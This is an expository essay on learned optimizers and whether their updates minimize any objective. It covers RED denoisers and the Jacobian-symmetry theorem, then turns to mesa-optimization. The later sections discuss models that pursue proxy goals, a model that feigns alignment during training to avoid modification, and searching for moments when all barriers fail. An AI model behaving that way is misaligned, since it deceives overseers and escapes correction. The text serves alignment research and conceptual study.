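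*Celo2* restricts the trained part in a different way. Engineers set the learning rate and the decay rates of its three momentum averages, so its timescales can be read from the code, whereas Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to extract timescales from a Jacobian. The trained part is a tiny network, with eight units per layer, that turns these averages and related features into a direction for each parameter. A handwritten procedure then orthogonalizes the result, which roughly evens out its strength in different directions, and rescales it. In one comparison, on a language model of 124 million parameters, a version of Celo2 differed from the handwritten optimizer Muon only in what went into the orthogonalizing step, and the final losses were nearly the same, at 3.3559 and 3.3564. An inspector would want to examine the handwritten parts at least as closely as the network.

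These designs partly address the complaint that the evidence comes from toy problems. Celo2 works on billion-parameter models, and anyone can see where it stores its memory and how it sets the step size. But these designs use a different kind of optimizer, so they don't show that the older kind, which keeps all its memory in a recurrent network, would stay readable at that scale.

### From the mechanism to the objective

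Someone can also know how a rule works without knowing what it minimizes, because a rule with momentum, clipping and a schedule responds in the same way to the gradients of any function. Defenders answer that the training code specifies the objective, since the rule follows the gradients it receives and people decide which function they come from. But the guarantee that small gradient steps lower the loss doesn't extend to a GRU with five interacting mechanisms. In the experiments of Sobotka and colleagues, learned optimizers trained on 200-step runs began to raise the loss after about 500 steps on two of the three kinds of network.

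Even with an optimizer's complete formula, people may not be able to tell what objective it minimizes. Lion's update rule was public from the start, but only later theoretical work showed that Lion, like AdamW, solves a constrained version of the problem it is given, in which weight decay limits the size of the parameters.

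## The view that a learned update may have no objective at all

Theorists eventually found an objective for Lion, but some updates have no objective. If a network's steps are not the gradient of any function, the question of what it minimizes may have no answer, or several. Researchers in image reconstruction encountered this problem early, when they took algorithms that minimized an explicit function and replaced one step with a denoiser, a program that removes noise from images.

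### Denoisers in place of a minimization step

A camera or scanner records b = Ax + noise, where x is the true image, written as a list of pixel values, and A is a known matrix that describes the blur, missing pixels or other effects of the instrument. Many images fit b about equally well, so the usual method picks the x that minimizes

‖Ax − b‖²/(2σ²) + λρ(x)

The first term measures how poorly the image fits the data, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The function ρ, called the regularizer, is high for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. λρ(x) can be read as minus the logarithm of the image's prior probability, which makes the minimizer the most probable image given the data. A good ρ is hard to write down because nobody has a formula for what natural images look like.

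A popular algorithm for this problem, ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), works with two copies of the image, x and v, and a running record u of how they disagree:

x ← the minimizer of ‖Ax − b‖²/(2σ²) + (β/2)‖x − v + u‖²

v ← the minimizer of λρ(v) + (β/2)‖v − (x + u)‖²

u ← u + x − v

The regularizer appears only in the middle line, which solves the same problem as removing Gaussian noise from x + u. In 2013 Singanallur Venkatakrishnan, Charles Bouman and Brendt Wohlberg therefore replaced that line with a call to an existing denoiser. The method, known as plug-and-play, works well with many denoisers. But most good denoisers, whether handwritten or trained, do not come from a regularizer, so ρ no longer appears in the program. Romano, Elad and Milanfar objected in *The Little Engine that Could* (2016) that such an algorithm may run with "no underlying cost function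 to serve".

In a simple case, the missing function can be recovered. *Performance Analysis of Plug-and-Play ADMM* (2018) considers denoisers that multiply the image by a fixed symmetric matrix W, and shows that the algorithm then minimizes the misfit plus (β/2) xᵀ(W⁻¹ − I)x. Here β, an internal setting of ADMM, replaces the weight λ. In ordinary ADMM on convex functions, β affects how fast the algorithm reaches the answer but not the answer. With these denoisers, adjusting β to speed up the algorithm also changes what it minimizes.

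### Regularization by denoising

Romano and colleagues wanted to keep the denoiser and have a written function as well. Let D(x) be the denoiser's output for the image x, so that the residual x − D(x) is what the denoiser would remove. Their method, regularization by denoising (RED), builds a regularizer from the residual:

ρ(x) = ½ xᵀ(x − D(x))

This is zero if the denoiser leaves the image alone. They argued that under mild conditions the gradient of ρ is simply the residual, x − D(x). If so, a gradient step needs one call to the denoiser and no derivatives of it:

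x ← x − η [ Aᵀ(Ax − b)/σ² + λ(x − D(x)) ]

where η is the step size. The main condition is local homogeneity, which means that D(cx) = cD(x) for c close to 1, so that making a photograph 1 percent brighter makes the denoised version 1 percent brighter too. RED achieved state-of-the-art results for its time in deblurring and in raising the resolution of images, and it seemed to have put the objective back on the page.

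### The symmetry condition and the impossibility theorem

Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, noticed that with many practical denoisers the RED algorithms did not minimize the RED objective. They recalculated the gradient. With J(x) for the Jacobian of D, the product rule gives

∇ρ(x) = x − ½ D(x) − ½ J(x)ᵀx

Local homogeneity implies that J(x)x = D(x), but the formula contains the transpose, J(x)ᵀ. If J is symmetric, the transpose makes no difference, so the two halves add up to D(x) and the gradient is the residual, as claimed. Otherwise, the gradient of ρ differs from the residual that the algorithm follows.

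Reehorst and Schniter proved that no regularizer has the residual x − D(x) as its gradient when J, the Jacobian of the denoiser D, is asymmetric. Their proof applies the Jacobian test for a potential to the denoiser. If some regularizer ρ had x − D(x) as its gradient, D(x) would be the gradient of ½‖x‖² − ρ(x), and J would have to be symmetric. Adding the gradient of the misfit term doesn't change this, because its Jacobian, AᵀA/σ², is symmetric and can't cancel the asymmetry in J.

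Some denoisers do have an exactly symmetric Jacobian. One classical kind takes a wavelet transform of the image, shrinks each coefficient separately and transforms back. The Jacobian is also symmetric for any denoiser that returns the most probable clean image, or the average clean image, under some prior. A network trained with squared error only approximates that average, and the remaining error can make its Jacobian asymmetric.

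To measure how asymmetric real denoisers are, Reehorst and Schniter changed one input pixel at a time by a tiny amount and recorded how every output pixel responded. They used 17 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a size at which J already has 65,536 entries. They measured asymmetry as ‖J − Jᵀ‖² divided by ‖J‖², which is 0 for a symmetric matrix and at most 4. They also compared the true gradient of the RED regularizer with the residual x − D(x) and with a formula that assumes homogeneity but allows asymmetry.

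| Denoiser | Asymmetry of J | Relative error of the residual as a gradient | Relative error when the formula allows for asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | about 0 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| Median filter | 1.50 | 0.904 | about 0 |
| Non-local means | 0.250 | 0.829 | 0.0446 |
| BM3D | 1.22 | 0.790 | 0.447 |
| TNRD (trained) | 0.0378 | 0.416 | 0.356 |
| DnCNN (trained) | 0.0172 | 1.76 | 1.69 |

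Reehorst and Schniter describe every Jacobian but the first as far from symmetric. That description fits the median filter better than it fits DnCNN, a convolutional network. DnCNN's asymmetry of 0.0172 means that the antisymmetric part of J holds about 0.4 percent of the squared size of J. The last two columns show that most of DnCNN's large gradient error comes from imperfect homogeneity, whereas asymmetry accounts for all of the median filter's error. The theorem still applies to DnCNN, since any asymmetry rules out an exact potential, but these numbers are consistent with the existence of a function whose gradient is close to the trained network's residual.

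They also checked whether the supposed objective decreases as the algorithm runs. Using the median filter, they ran RED's steepest-descent algorithm on a noisy picture of a starfish. The images converged to a point where the data term and the denoiser term cancelled, as the algorithm requires, but the RED objective did not decrease along the way. For all six denoisers, two-dimensional slices through the objective showed that its minimum was not where the algorithm stops. Engineers therefore can't choose step sizes by watching the objective, as they often do in gradient descent. However, the experiment tested only one candidate function, and some other function could still have been decreasing.

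Specialists have accepted the result. In their 2025 review of the field, *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers*, Tan, Mukherjee and Tang restate the theorem and call the original view of RED "incorrect". The explicit regularizer is still used, though. *Net2Net* (2025) builds on it, lists differentiability and a symmetric Jacobian as conditions, and notes that various common denoisers do not meet them.

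Tan and colleagues distinguish two easily confused kinds of convergence. An algorithm may converge to a fixed point, an image that a further step leaves unchanged, or to a stationary point of some objective. They call fixed-point convergence the weakest form, because the fixed point generally does not minimize anything. To guarantee convergence to a stationary point, designers have to restrict the denoiser, for instance by building it as a gradient step. In a deblurring test on ten images, a method without a convergence proof slowly lost quality in later iterations, while five methods with a known objective held steady.

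### An update with no potential that still goes somewhere

A two-variable example shows how an update can lack a potential and still make progress. At the point (x, y), let the update be

u = −(x − y, x + y)

The off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are 1 and −1, so it fails the symmetry test. Integrating u around the unit circle also shows that it isn't a gradient. On an anticlockwise loop, the component of u along the direction of travel is −1 everywhere, so the integral is −2π. If u were −∇E for some function E, the integral would equal the drop in E from the start of the loop to the end, which is zero because they are the same point.

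Yet a step of size 0.1 from (1, 0) leads to (0.9, −0.1), and the squared distance to the origin falls from 1 to 0.82. The next step leads to (0.8, −0.18) and a squared distance of 0.6724. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.82, so the path spirals into the origin. The update always points 45 degrees away from the direct route to the origin, which is close enough for these steps to reduce the distance.

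This is also a small example of RED. If a "denoiser" rotates every point a quarter-turn clockwise, D(x, y) = (y, −x), the residual is (x − y, x + y). The RED formula gives ρ = ½(x² + y²), but the gradient of ρ is (x, y), which differs from the residual. Unlike in the starfish experiment, ρ still falls here.

It is tempting to conclude that the update minimizes x² + y². Along the continuous flow, where dx/dt = −x + y and dy/dt = −x − y, this function changes at the rate

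2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y²

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But x² + y²/2 changes at the rate

2x(−x + y) + y(−x − y) = −2x² + xy − y²

This is also negative, since it equals −2(x − y/4)² − (7/8)y². In fact, the function x² + cy² falls for every c between about 0.17 and 5.83. A Lyapunov function is one that falls along a process and is lowest where the process comes to rest, and a process that has one has infinitely many.

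All these functions agree that the origin is best, but they disagree about the rest of the plane. The point (1, 0) is better than (0, 1.2) under x² + y², with a value of 1 against 1.44, but worse under x² + y²/2, with 1 against 0.72. The update gives no basis for choosing between these rankings, which would matter to someone who wanted to reuse the objective, as Universal Planning Networks did with its planner's distance.

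Gradient descent also lowers many functions. For example, the gradient flow of ½(x² + y²) lowers x² + y²/2 as well. But its steps match the gradient of ½(x² + y²), which singles out that function up to an added constant. An update without a potential doesn't match the gradient of any function, so we can't use this method to single out one of the functions it lowers.

Whether an update has a Lyapunov function can also depend on its step size. With a step of 1, the example cycles through (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so it has no Lyapunov function at this step size. Gradient descent can cycle too if its steps are too large, so finding out what a rule lowers requires examining the rule together with its step size.

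### Momentum, scores and equilibria

Momentum is a good reason not to read too much into an asymmetric Jacobian. Take the loss ½x² and a continuous version of momentum with velocity v and friction c:

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −x − cv

The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are again 1 and −1, so the joint motion of x and v has no potential, even though momentum clearly has an objective. The loss can rise for a while when x overshoots the minimum, but ½x² + ½v² changes at the rate −cv² and so never rises. Tan and colleagues give a similar theorem for an algorithm that blends each new image with the previous one. If the two images are weighted equally and the steps are small enough, the objective plus a quarter of the squared length of the last step never increases, though the objective alone might.

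So failing the symmetry test is poor evidence that a rule has no purpose, especially for learned optimizers with a hidden state, since many of them contain something like momentum. But people know what momentum is for because the loss appears in its formula, and RED with an asymmetric denoiser has no such loss.

Reehorst and Schniter offer a replacement for the lost objective, based on a result in statistics called Tweedie's formula. If an image carries Gaussian noise of variance σ², the ideal denoiser in the sense of mean squared error satisfies

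D(x) − x = σ² ∇ log p(x)

where p is the probability density of noisy images. The gradient on the right, known as the score, points towards more probable images. A trained denoiser approximates the ideal one, so its residual approximates the score, and the squared error in one is proportional to the squared error in the other. On this reading, RED tries to match the gradient of a log-probability without ever computing the probability.

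The score interpretation gives the update a definite meaning and explains why a better denoiser should give better steps. The steps still may not be an exact gradient, because the network's error need not be the gradient of any function. Reehorst and Schniter point to a parallel in Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's work on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. When the compressing and reconstructing halves have separate weights, the Jacobian is asymmetric, so no valid energy function exists.

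Even for a perfect denoiser, the function it implicitly minimizes depends on the algorithm around it. Fermanian, Le Pendu and Guillemot (2022), in *PnP-ReG*, note that the ideal denoiser under one prior also exactly solves a minimization problem under a second, generally different prior. The log-probability in Tweedie's formula is therefore generally not the regularizer that the same denoiser implies when it replaces the middle line of ADMM.

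Others have stopped asking for a function. Buzzard, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Plug-and-Play Unplugged*, define the answer as a balance of forces. Each component i, such as a denoiser or a step that improves the fit to the data, is a map Fᵢ from images to images. A consensus equilibrium is an image x* with offsets uᵢ such that

Fᵢ(x* + uᵢ) = x* for every i, and the weighted average of the uᵢ is zero

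At equilibrium, all the components return the same image, and the adjustments needed to make them agree cancel out. Buzzard and colleagues prove that if every component Fᵢ solves an ADMM-style minimization with a convex function, the equilibria are exactly the minimizers of the weighted sum of those functions. Otherwise, an equilibrium can exist with no underlying optimization. In one experiment, they combined several neural denoisers, none tuned to the image's noise level, and the equilibrium was better than any single denoiser's output.

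Reehorst and Schniter show that when the task is only to denoise b and the weights are equal, RED stops at an equilibrium, an image x where b − x = x − D(x). There, the data pull the image towards b as hard as the denoiser pulls it the other way. Anyone can check a proposed answer by calculating both pulls, which makes inspection easier. But the condition only tests whether an image is an equilibrium, so it doesn't rank two images that fail the test. There may also be several equilibria. Buzzard and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the smallest offsets, which amounts to adding a criterion that isn't part of the equilibrium condition.

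### Decreasing functions for anything that converges

A more general reply is that any process that converges lowers something. Suppose the states x(0), x(1), … approach a rest point x* fast enough for the following sum to be finite:

V(x(k)) = ‖x(k) − x*‖² + ‖x(k+1) − x*‖² + …

Each step removes the first term, so V falls until the process reaches x*, and this requires no symmetry. For one version of RED, the distance to x* can replace the sum. Reehorst and Schniter prove that this version converges if the misfit is convex, a step parameter is large enough, a fixed point exists and the denoiser never moves two images further apart. Under these conditions, a standard property of such maps ensures that no step increases the distance to a fixed point.

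This rules out cycles and runaway growth, which would matter to users of a medical scanner. But like the bottle cap's reward function, it is nearly empty as an account of an objective. Minimizing V only means getting closer to wherever the process is going, and nobody can evaluate V without first finding that point, x*. The only reason to prefer x* is that the process ends there.

The process isn't guaranteed to converge either, though it can be useful without converging. When Reehorst and Schniter added momentum to RED and used the trained denoiser TNRD to deblur the starfish image, the new version reached a given quality in 15 iterations, compared with about 50 for the original methods. But the distance between successive images did not shrink to zero, which suggests that the algorithm had entered a cycle. Tan and colleagues report that this accelerated version still has no convergence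 theory. With the wavelet denoiser, which does have an objective, every algorithm converged, but the final images were more than 1 decibel worse than those from around iteration 20.

Many learned updates run for a fixed number of steps and then stop, so nobody trains them to have a rest point. Such an update may decrease some function over the number of steps it was trained for, but no function beyond that. This would fit the learned optimizers whose loss began to rise on longer runs.

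### Giving up the separate objective on purpose

Some designers have dropped the objective deliberately. Putzky and Welling (2017), in *Recurrent Inference Machines for Solving Inverse Problems*, begin with gradient ascent on the probability of an image given the data:

x(t+1) = x(t) + γ(t) [ ∇ log p(b|x(t)) + ∇ log p(x(t)) ]

Here log p(b|x) measures the fit to the data, p(x) is the prior and γ is a step size. They observe that the algorithm uses the gradient of the prior but never its value. "If never used, learning a prior appears to be unnecessary," they write, so a network might as well learn the gradient directly. Somebody also has to choose the step sizes, so the network can learn those too. Adding a hidden state s gives the Recurrent Inference Machine:

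x(t+1) = x(t) + m( ∇ log p(b|x(t)), x(t), s(t+1), φ )

where a second output of the network updates s. (The actual system works in transformed coordinates that keep pixel values within range.) Their case for merging everything is practical. A more expressive prior usually makes the optimization harder, and engineers end up adapting the optimizer to the prior anyway, so keeping the two apart brings less modularity than it promises.

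The network takes the data term as an input, so a user can change A without retraining. The training loss is the squared error between the true image and the current estimate, summed over 20 steps with equal weights, as in the 2016 optimizer. The loss has no term favouring steps that are the gradient of some function.

Putzky and Welling trained three networks to reconstruct image patches from random projections. The first was the full machine, and the second lacked the hidden state. The third, which most resembled the 2016 LSTM, received gradients but not the current image. It produced the lowest-quality reconstructions, and its results got clearly worse after the 20 steps it had trained on. It also failed when the task changed to filling in missing pixels, while the two networks that received the current image still worked.

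The full machine also did well against specialized methods. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. On grey images with noise of standard deviation 25, a machine trained only on random projections scored 28.67, compared with 28.56 for BM3D and 28.85 for the best competing neural network. After training on denoising itself, the machine reached 28.91. It scored 27.01 when quadrupling the resolution of colour images, against 26.85 for the best alternative. These margins are small, but they suggest that a designer in 2017 could drop the separate objective without losing quality.

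Putzky and Welling take the network's success on tasks it wasn't trained for as a sign that it has learned "something reminiscent of a prior". *Reconstructing missing seismic data using Deep Learning* (2021), which uses the same design for seismic surveys, likewise describes the network as learning inference and a prior jointly. In both cases the prior is a tendency of the steps to lead towards natural images, not a function that someone could evaluate on two images to see which is more natural. The quarter-turn example shows that steps can lead reliably to one place without determining how to rank the others. The misfit is still in the program, like the planner's distance under a trained rule, but nothing requires the steps to reduce it.

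Fermanian and colleagues regard this as a drawback. They find it unclear how to interpret an update network trained from end to end, because it mixes knowledge about images with features of the particular task. Their alternative is a network G that plays the part of the regularizer's gradient and works across tasks. They train it to satisfy

σ² G(D(z)) = z − D(z)

for noisy images z, a condition that holds if D exactly solves a minimization with a differentiable regularizer. Since an ordinary trained denoiser may not do so for any regularizer, they adjust D and G together, which worked significantly better than leaving D fixed. G still outputs its list of numbers directly, however, and its architecture does not force its Jacobian to be symmetric, so even a network trained to imitate a gradient may not be the gradient of any function.

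## The view that a learned optimizer can hold an objective of its own

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce a model that internally represents an objective different from the one its designers wrote down. An update that minimizes nothing can't have this problem.

### Two ways to get a trained optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective function that the system itself represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible parameters and the loss is written into the program. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves also qualifies. An image classifier generally doesn't, because although training has shaped it to make few errors, it normally labels a photograph without comparing candidates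 against a criterion.

Training can therefore involve two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the resulting model also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer, using a Greek word they translate as "below" as the opposite of "meta". The 2016 work was meta-optimization because its aim was to produce an optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is trained for some other task, such as getting through mazes, and comes to search because searching helps with that task. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and doesn't imply a smaller agent inside it.

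A system can optimize another system and also be a mesa-optimizer itself. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of AI services that build other AI services, where a service in the middle of the chain optimizes the one below it and might be a mesa-optimizer with respect to the one above. A learned optimizer is in the same position because it trains a model and was itself produced by meta-training. It could in principle choose its updates by a search with its own criterion, whatever loss it is given. An optimizer with access to the whole model would be better able to do this than the 2016 LSTM.

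Later papers apply the term "mesa-optimization" to processes inside language models. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues use it to mean a learned process that runs while the model computes an output. They write that transformers, the networks behind most language models, may owe their performance to a bias towards mesa-optimization. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list it as an open question whether in-context learning works this way.

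### Why training might favour a search

Hubinger and colleagues support their expectation with a small model. Suppose that finding a good policy means halving the space of possible policies some number of times, and count each halving as one bit of optimization. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a model that can contribute x bits of search by itself in any situation. The remaining bits go into tuning the model by hand-me-down rules, and training has to divide them among the N situations. Each situation then receives

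(P − f(x))/N + x

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. To see the effect, take P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and search raises the total only from 50 to 50.5. With 20 situations, the best x is 10. Search then takes up the whole budget and doubles the total from 5 to 10.

They describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most questionable is probably that every situation needs a completely separate policy. If a rule learned in one situation also helps in others, training doesn't have to divide its effort by N, and the advantage of search shrinks.

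Their other argument is that a program for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of the turns in one long maze, so a bias towards simple models could produce a general maze solver even from a single training maze. A penalty on running time works against this, because it favours answers computed in advance during training. Gradient descent may also fail to reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that most models were probably collections of well-tuned heuristics, since developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. That reason is weaker now that some models reason at length before answering.

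### Red doors

Now suppose that training has produced a mesa-optimizer. Write O_base for the base objective, O_mesa for the model's own criterion, and π for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relationship in two lines, with both scores averaged over the environment:

θ* = the θ that maximizes O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the π that maximizes O_mesa(π), given θ

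O_mesa doesn't appear in the first line. Training scores only the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in training receive the same score. O_base isn't part of the computation after training. It influenced which weights training produced, but the finished model runs on those weights alone, including whatever criterion they encode. This is why Hubinger and colleagues say that a network's internal workings determine its mesa-objective.

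Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective gives 1 for reaching something red. Both give the same score in every training maze. If the agent is then tested in a maze with blue doors and with red objects that aren't doors, it might go to a blue door, in which case it is robustly aligned with the base objective. Or it might navigate skilfully to the red objects, which they call pseudo-alignment. An agent that got lost would be less of a worry, because it wouldn't be good at reaching the wrong thing.

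Mazes with doors of several colours would separate these two objectives, but better data isn't always enough. In a hypothetical task, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else can turn it on, and reward arrives only with the light. The delay makes it clear from the data that the reward is for the light and not the press. But a model that maximizes button presses and a model that maximizes light will both press as often as they can, so training can't distinguish them by comparing their outputs.

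Proxies may even have an advantage over the intended objective, since many objectives fit the training data and some will be simpler or need less computation at run time. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, while warning that it is only an analogy. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who wants to avoid pain doesn't need that calculation.

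A behavioural objective is the reward function an observer would infer from what a system does. In the red-door mazes, the agent's movements don't show whether it is seeking doors or red things, though an agent that runs a search is already using one criterion or the other. A bottle cap has a behavioural objective but no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a model that has worked out the base objective and pursues it only to avoid being modified. Its behaviour in training would look perfect, so an observer would have to look inside the model to find its objective.

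### From a supplied loss to a stored one

The evidence that a network could learn such a search is indirect. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues cite Universal Planning Networks, the 2016 optimizer, TreeQN (a game-playing agent with a built-in tree search), and RL² (a reinforcement learning agent by Yan Duan and others). They infer from these that a network could learn a planner's whole search.

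The claim that a learned optimizer can hold an objective of its own is hard to fault, but it is much less informative about how likely this is. A planner with its own search has to propose plans, predict their results, score them and improve them. The 2016 LSTM learned only the improvement step, and because its gradients came from outside, it never had to represent the objective f. The planning network learned a useful distance, but only with gradient descent built in. Without outside gradients or built-in descent, a network could satisfy the imitation loss by learning a scoring function and searching with it, or by learning to turn a scene and a goal into actions more directly. Neither experiment shows which of these training would find.

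Hubinger and colleagues regard RL² agents as the nearest thing to mesa-optimizers in the research of the time. After training on many tasks, such an agent can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. This doesn't show whether the agent compares options against a stored criterion or follows a rule of thumb, because any competent policy for an unfamiliar row of slot machines has to try several and then favour the one that pays best. These agents also receive the reward as an input, so they too can work from a signal that somebody else supplies.

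### Does a search need a separate objective?

A network might perform search without having an identifiable objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

A program can hold information about its objective in more than one place. The route-finding algorithm A*, for example, ranks each partial route by its length so far plus an estimate of the distance still to go. If a programmer changes the destination but leaves the old estimate in place, the search will look first towards the old destination. The estimate therefore also contains information about the goal, although only the destination is labeled as the goal. In a trained network, the process that proposes candidates could matter more than the process that scores them. If a network compares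 ten plans, and all ten come from habits that already lead towards red things, the scoring rule explains little about where the agent ends up.

Alex Flint offers something like a test for separability in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target that it reaches equally well. A robot that carries a vase to one spot is retargetable, because altering a few memory cells will send it to another, while a ball rolling into a valley is not. A tree falls in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once. By this standard, a network's objective can be more or less separate, depending on how small a change would redirect the network.

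### Steering without searching

Flint's definition of optimization doesn't require a stored objective. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)² qualifies. If someone overwrites its current estimate in the middle of a run, later steps will correct the error. A growing tree also qualifies, but a bottle cap doesn't, because a water molecule that gets out of the bottle doesn't tend to go back in. The quarter-turn update that spirals into the origin would also count, though it has no potential function.

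Abram Demski objected to Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition soon after it appeared. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski separates systems that try many candidates and keep the best from controllers, which get only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, travels a single path and has to steer well the whole way. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and still compute its course from a formula, in which case it has no goal under the definition. Such controllers needn't represent what they are steering towards. Demski thinks they could be severely misaligned, although probably not through treachery planned in advance.

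The distinction fits learned optimizers rather well. Demski counts gradient descent as selection, but adds that any clever search contains some control, because it has to choose what to try next before the result is available. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network to make that choice. Much like the missile, their LSTM takes a step, receives the next gradient and continues, without ever comparing two possible steps. On this reading, the 2016 work is evidence that networks can learn control, but it is only loosely relevant to whether they learn to search.

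Some people prefer to define optimization by a system's internal structure because tests based on its effects can misclassify systems. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan used the example of a bottle cap, credited to Demski, to argue against saying that a system optimizes whatever would be much lower without it. By that test, a person's liver optimizes their bank balance. Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the test also misses real optimizers. If a second robot stands ready to tidy a room whenever the first one fails to, removing the first doesn't make the room less tidy, yet the first may still be planning how to tidy. Filan wanted a definition that people could apply to source code before running it, but said in a later review of the 2018 post that nobody had produced one, as far as he knew. *Defining optimization*,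 a page on agent foundations, also reports that the field has no accepted formal definition.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Filan also put the behavioural case to Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, asking why optimizers shouldn't be defined by behaviour, since gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent but replied that a searching model and a bundle of heuristics can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Which of them emerges then depends only on the training process's bias towards some internal structures over others, and studying that bias requires describing the structures.

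### Heuristics that fail in the same way

Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* (2019) that the definition of a mesa optimizer excludes its own leading example, humans. People rarely weigh more than a few options, and nobody has found an explicit objective function in the brain. Barnett preferred the term malign generalization, which describes a trained system that behaves so badly in use that complete failure would have been better. Rohin Shah strongly agreed in a newsletter and called it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense. He noted that the post had come out of a conversation with him, so his support was not independent.

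A second post, *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), supplies an example. A simulated lunar lander learns to touch down on a pad that is always red in training. Its whole policy might be a short list of cases:

- if red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50
- if red ground is to the right, do the reverse
- if red ground is directly below, run both at 35

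If the pad is blue and a crater is red, this lander will steer competently into the crater. This is the red-door failure, but the lander does no search and stores no objective. Barnett suggests that a far more capable agent could have the same outer structure and call on powerful subroutines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. The subroutines might search, but the fault would be in the list of cases.

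Hubinger replied that such a list is just an objective split into pieces, and is easy to read. He was more concerned about an agent whose objective and search keep changing each other, as seems to happen in people. He also doubted, with some uncertainty, that heuristics alone could make a system capable enough to be dangerous. Barnett answered that describing a calculator in the same way, as maximizing the probability of whatever its code outputs, would teach us nothing about it. That is a reason not to attribute objectives too loosely, but it doesn't address Hubinger's doubt about capability. The lander can't settle that doubt either, because its task is so easy.

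Another reply accepts that people are mostly not optimizers but denies that this matters. A commenter on Barnett's first post imagines three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Carol would leave only if she found a door open, and Bob lives like Carol but spends an hour a day planning to break out. If the prison has five independent barriers that each work 90 percent of the time, they will hold Carol with 99.999 percent reliability. Bob, like Alice, will look for a moment when all five fail together. So a system that searches only now and then can be nearly as dangerous as one that searches constantly. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors was willing to give up the claim that agents are optimizers, but still held that a system's goals generally differ from the criterion used to select it.

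That concession makes the danger more general and inspection harder. Barnett observes that a method for extracting a network's objective presupposes that the network has an explicit one. If the network's tendencies come from thousands of overlapping rules, the method may find nothing, or produce a summary that fails in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest avoiding some of this uncertainty by programming the search by hand and training a separate part of the system to predict the base objective. The predictor would have to be accurate even where an inaccurate prediction would have led to good actions, but it could still be wrong about blue doors if it had been trained only on red ones.

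## The view that the objective should be written into the model

Engineers were already combining a handwritten search with a trained scoring function before Hubinger and colleagues suggested it, but for other reasons: to use what they knew about a task, to prove that an algorithm converges, or to check an output before relying on it. In their designs, a person fixes the form of the run-time update so that it lowers a function named in the code, and training determines what that function computes.

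### Following the gradient of a learned scalar

The simplest design improves a draft answer z to a problem x by gradient descent on a learned energy E:

z ← z − α∇E(z; x)

where ∇ stands for derivatives with respect to z. E is a potential for these steps whatever the weights are, so the impossibility theorem about asymmetric denoisers can't apply.

Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017), in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, used this design for outputs with many interdependent parts. One task was to label which phrases in a sentence are the arguments of which verb. Two overlapping phrases can't both be arguments of the same verb, so for each overlapping pair they added a term w·SoftPlus(a + b − 1) to the energy. The values a and b, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the draft assigns the two labels, SoftPlus is a smooth increasing function, and w is a trained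 weight. A deep network computed other parts of the energy. They chose not to use the 2016 LSTM for the descent because it "diminishes the semantics of the energy". The same concern arises when a trained rule takes over the planning step in a Universal Planning Network.

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* supports the design with an argument based on 3-SAT, a logic problem in which one has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, with three variables per clause. An energy that counts the broken clauses is quick to compute and is zero exactly when the problem is solved, although finding a solution can take exponentially long. So a scoring function can be much simpler than the search it guides, which makes it a better candidate for inspection. But people wrote this energy by hand, and a learned one doesn't come with such a clear interpretation.

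In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. They wrote an energy whose gradient closely resembles a transformer block, and their model applies that block repeatedly. The update is −η∇E, where η is a matrix that training can adjust. If the model has no normalization layers and the steps are small, the energy can't rise as long as the symmetric part of η is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀηv is never negative, whatever the antisymmetric part is.

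The earlier two-variable update u = −(x − y, x + y) has this form, with E = ½(x² + y²) and

η = [ 1 −1 ; 1 1 ]

The update u = −η∇E lowers E because the symmetric part of η is the identity matrix, even though u is not the gradient of any function. The update lowers many other functions too, but a designer who writes it as −η∇E specifies E as the intended objective.

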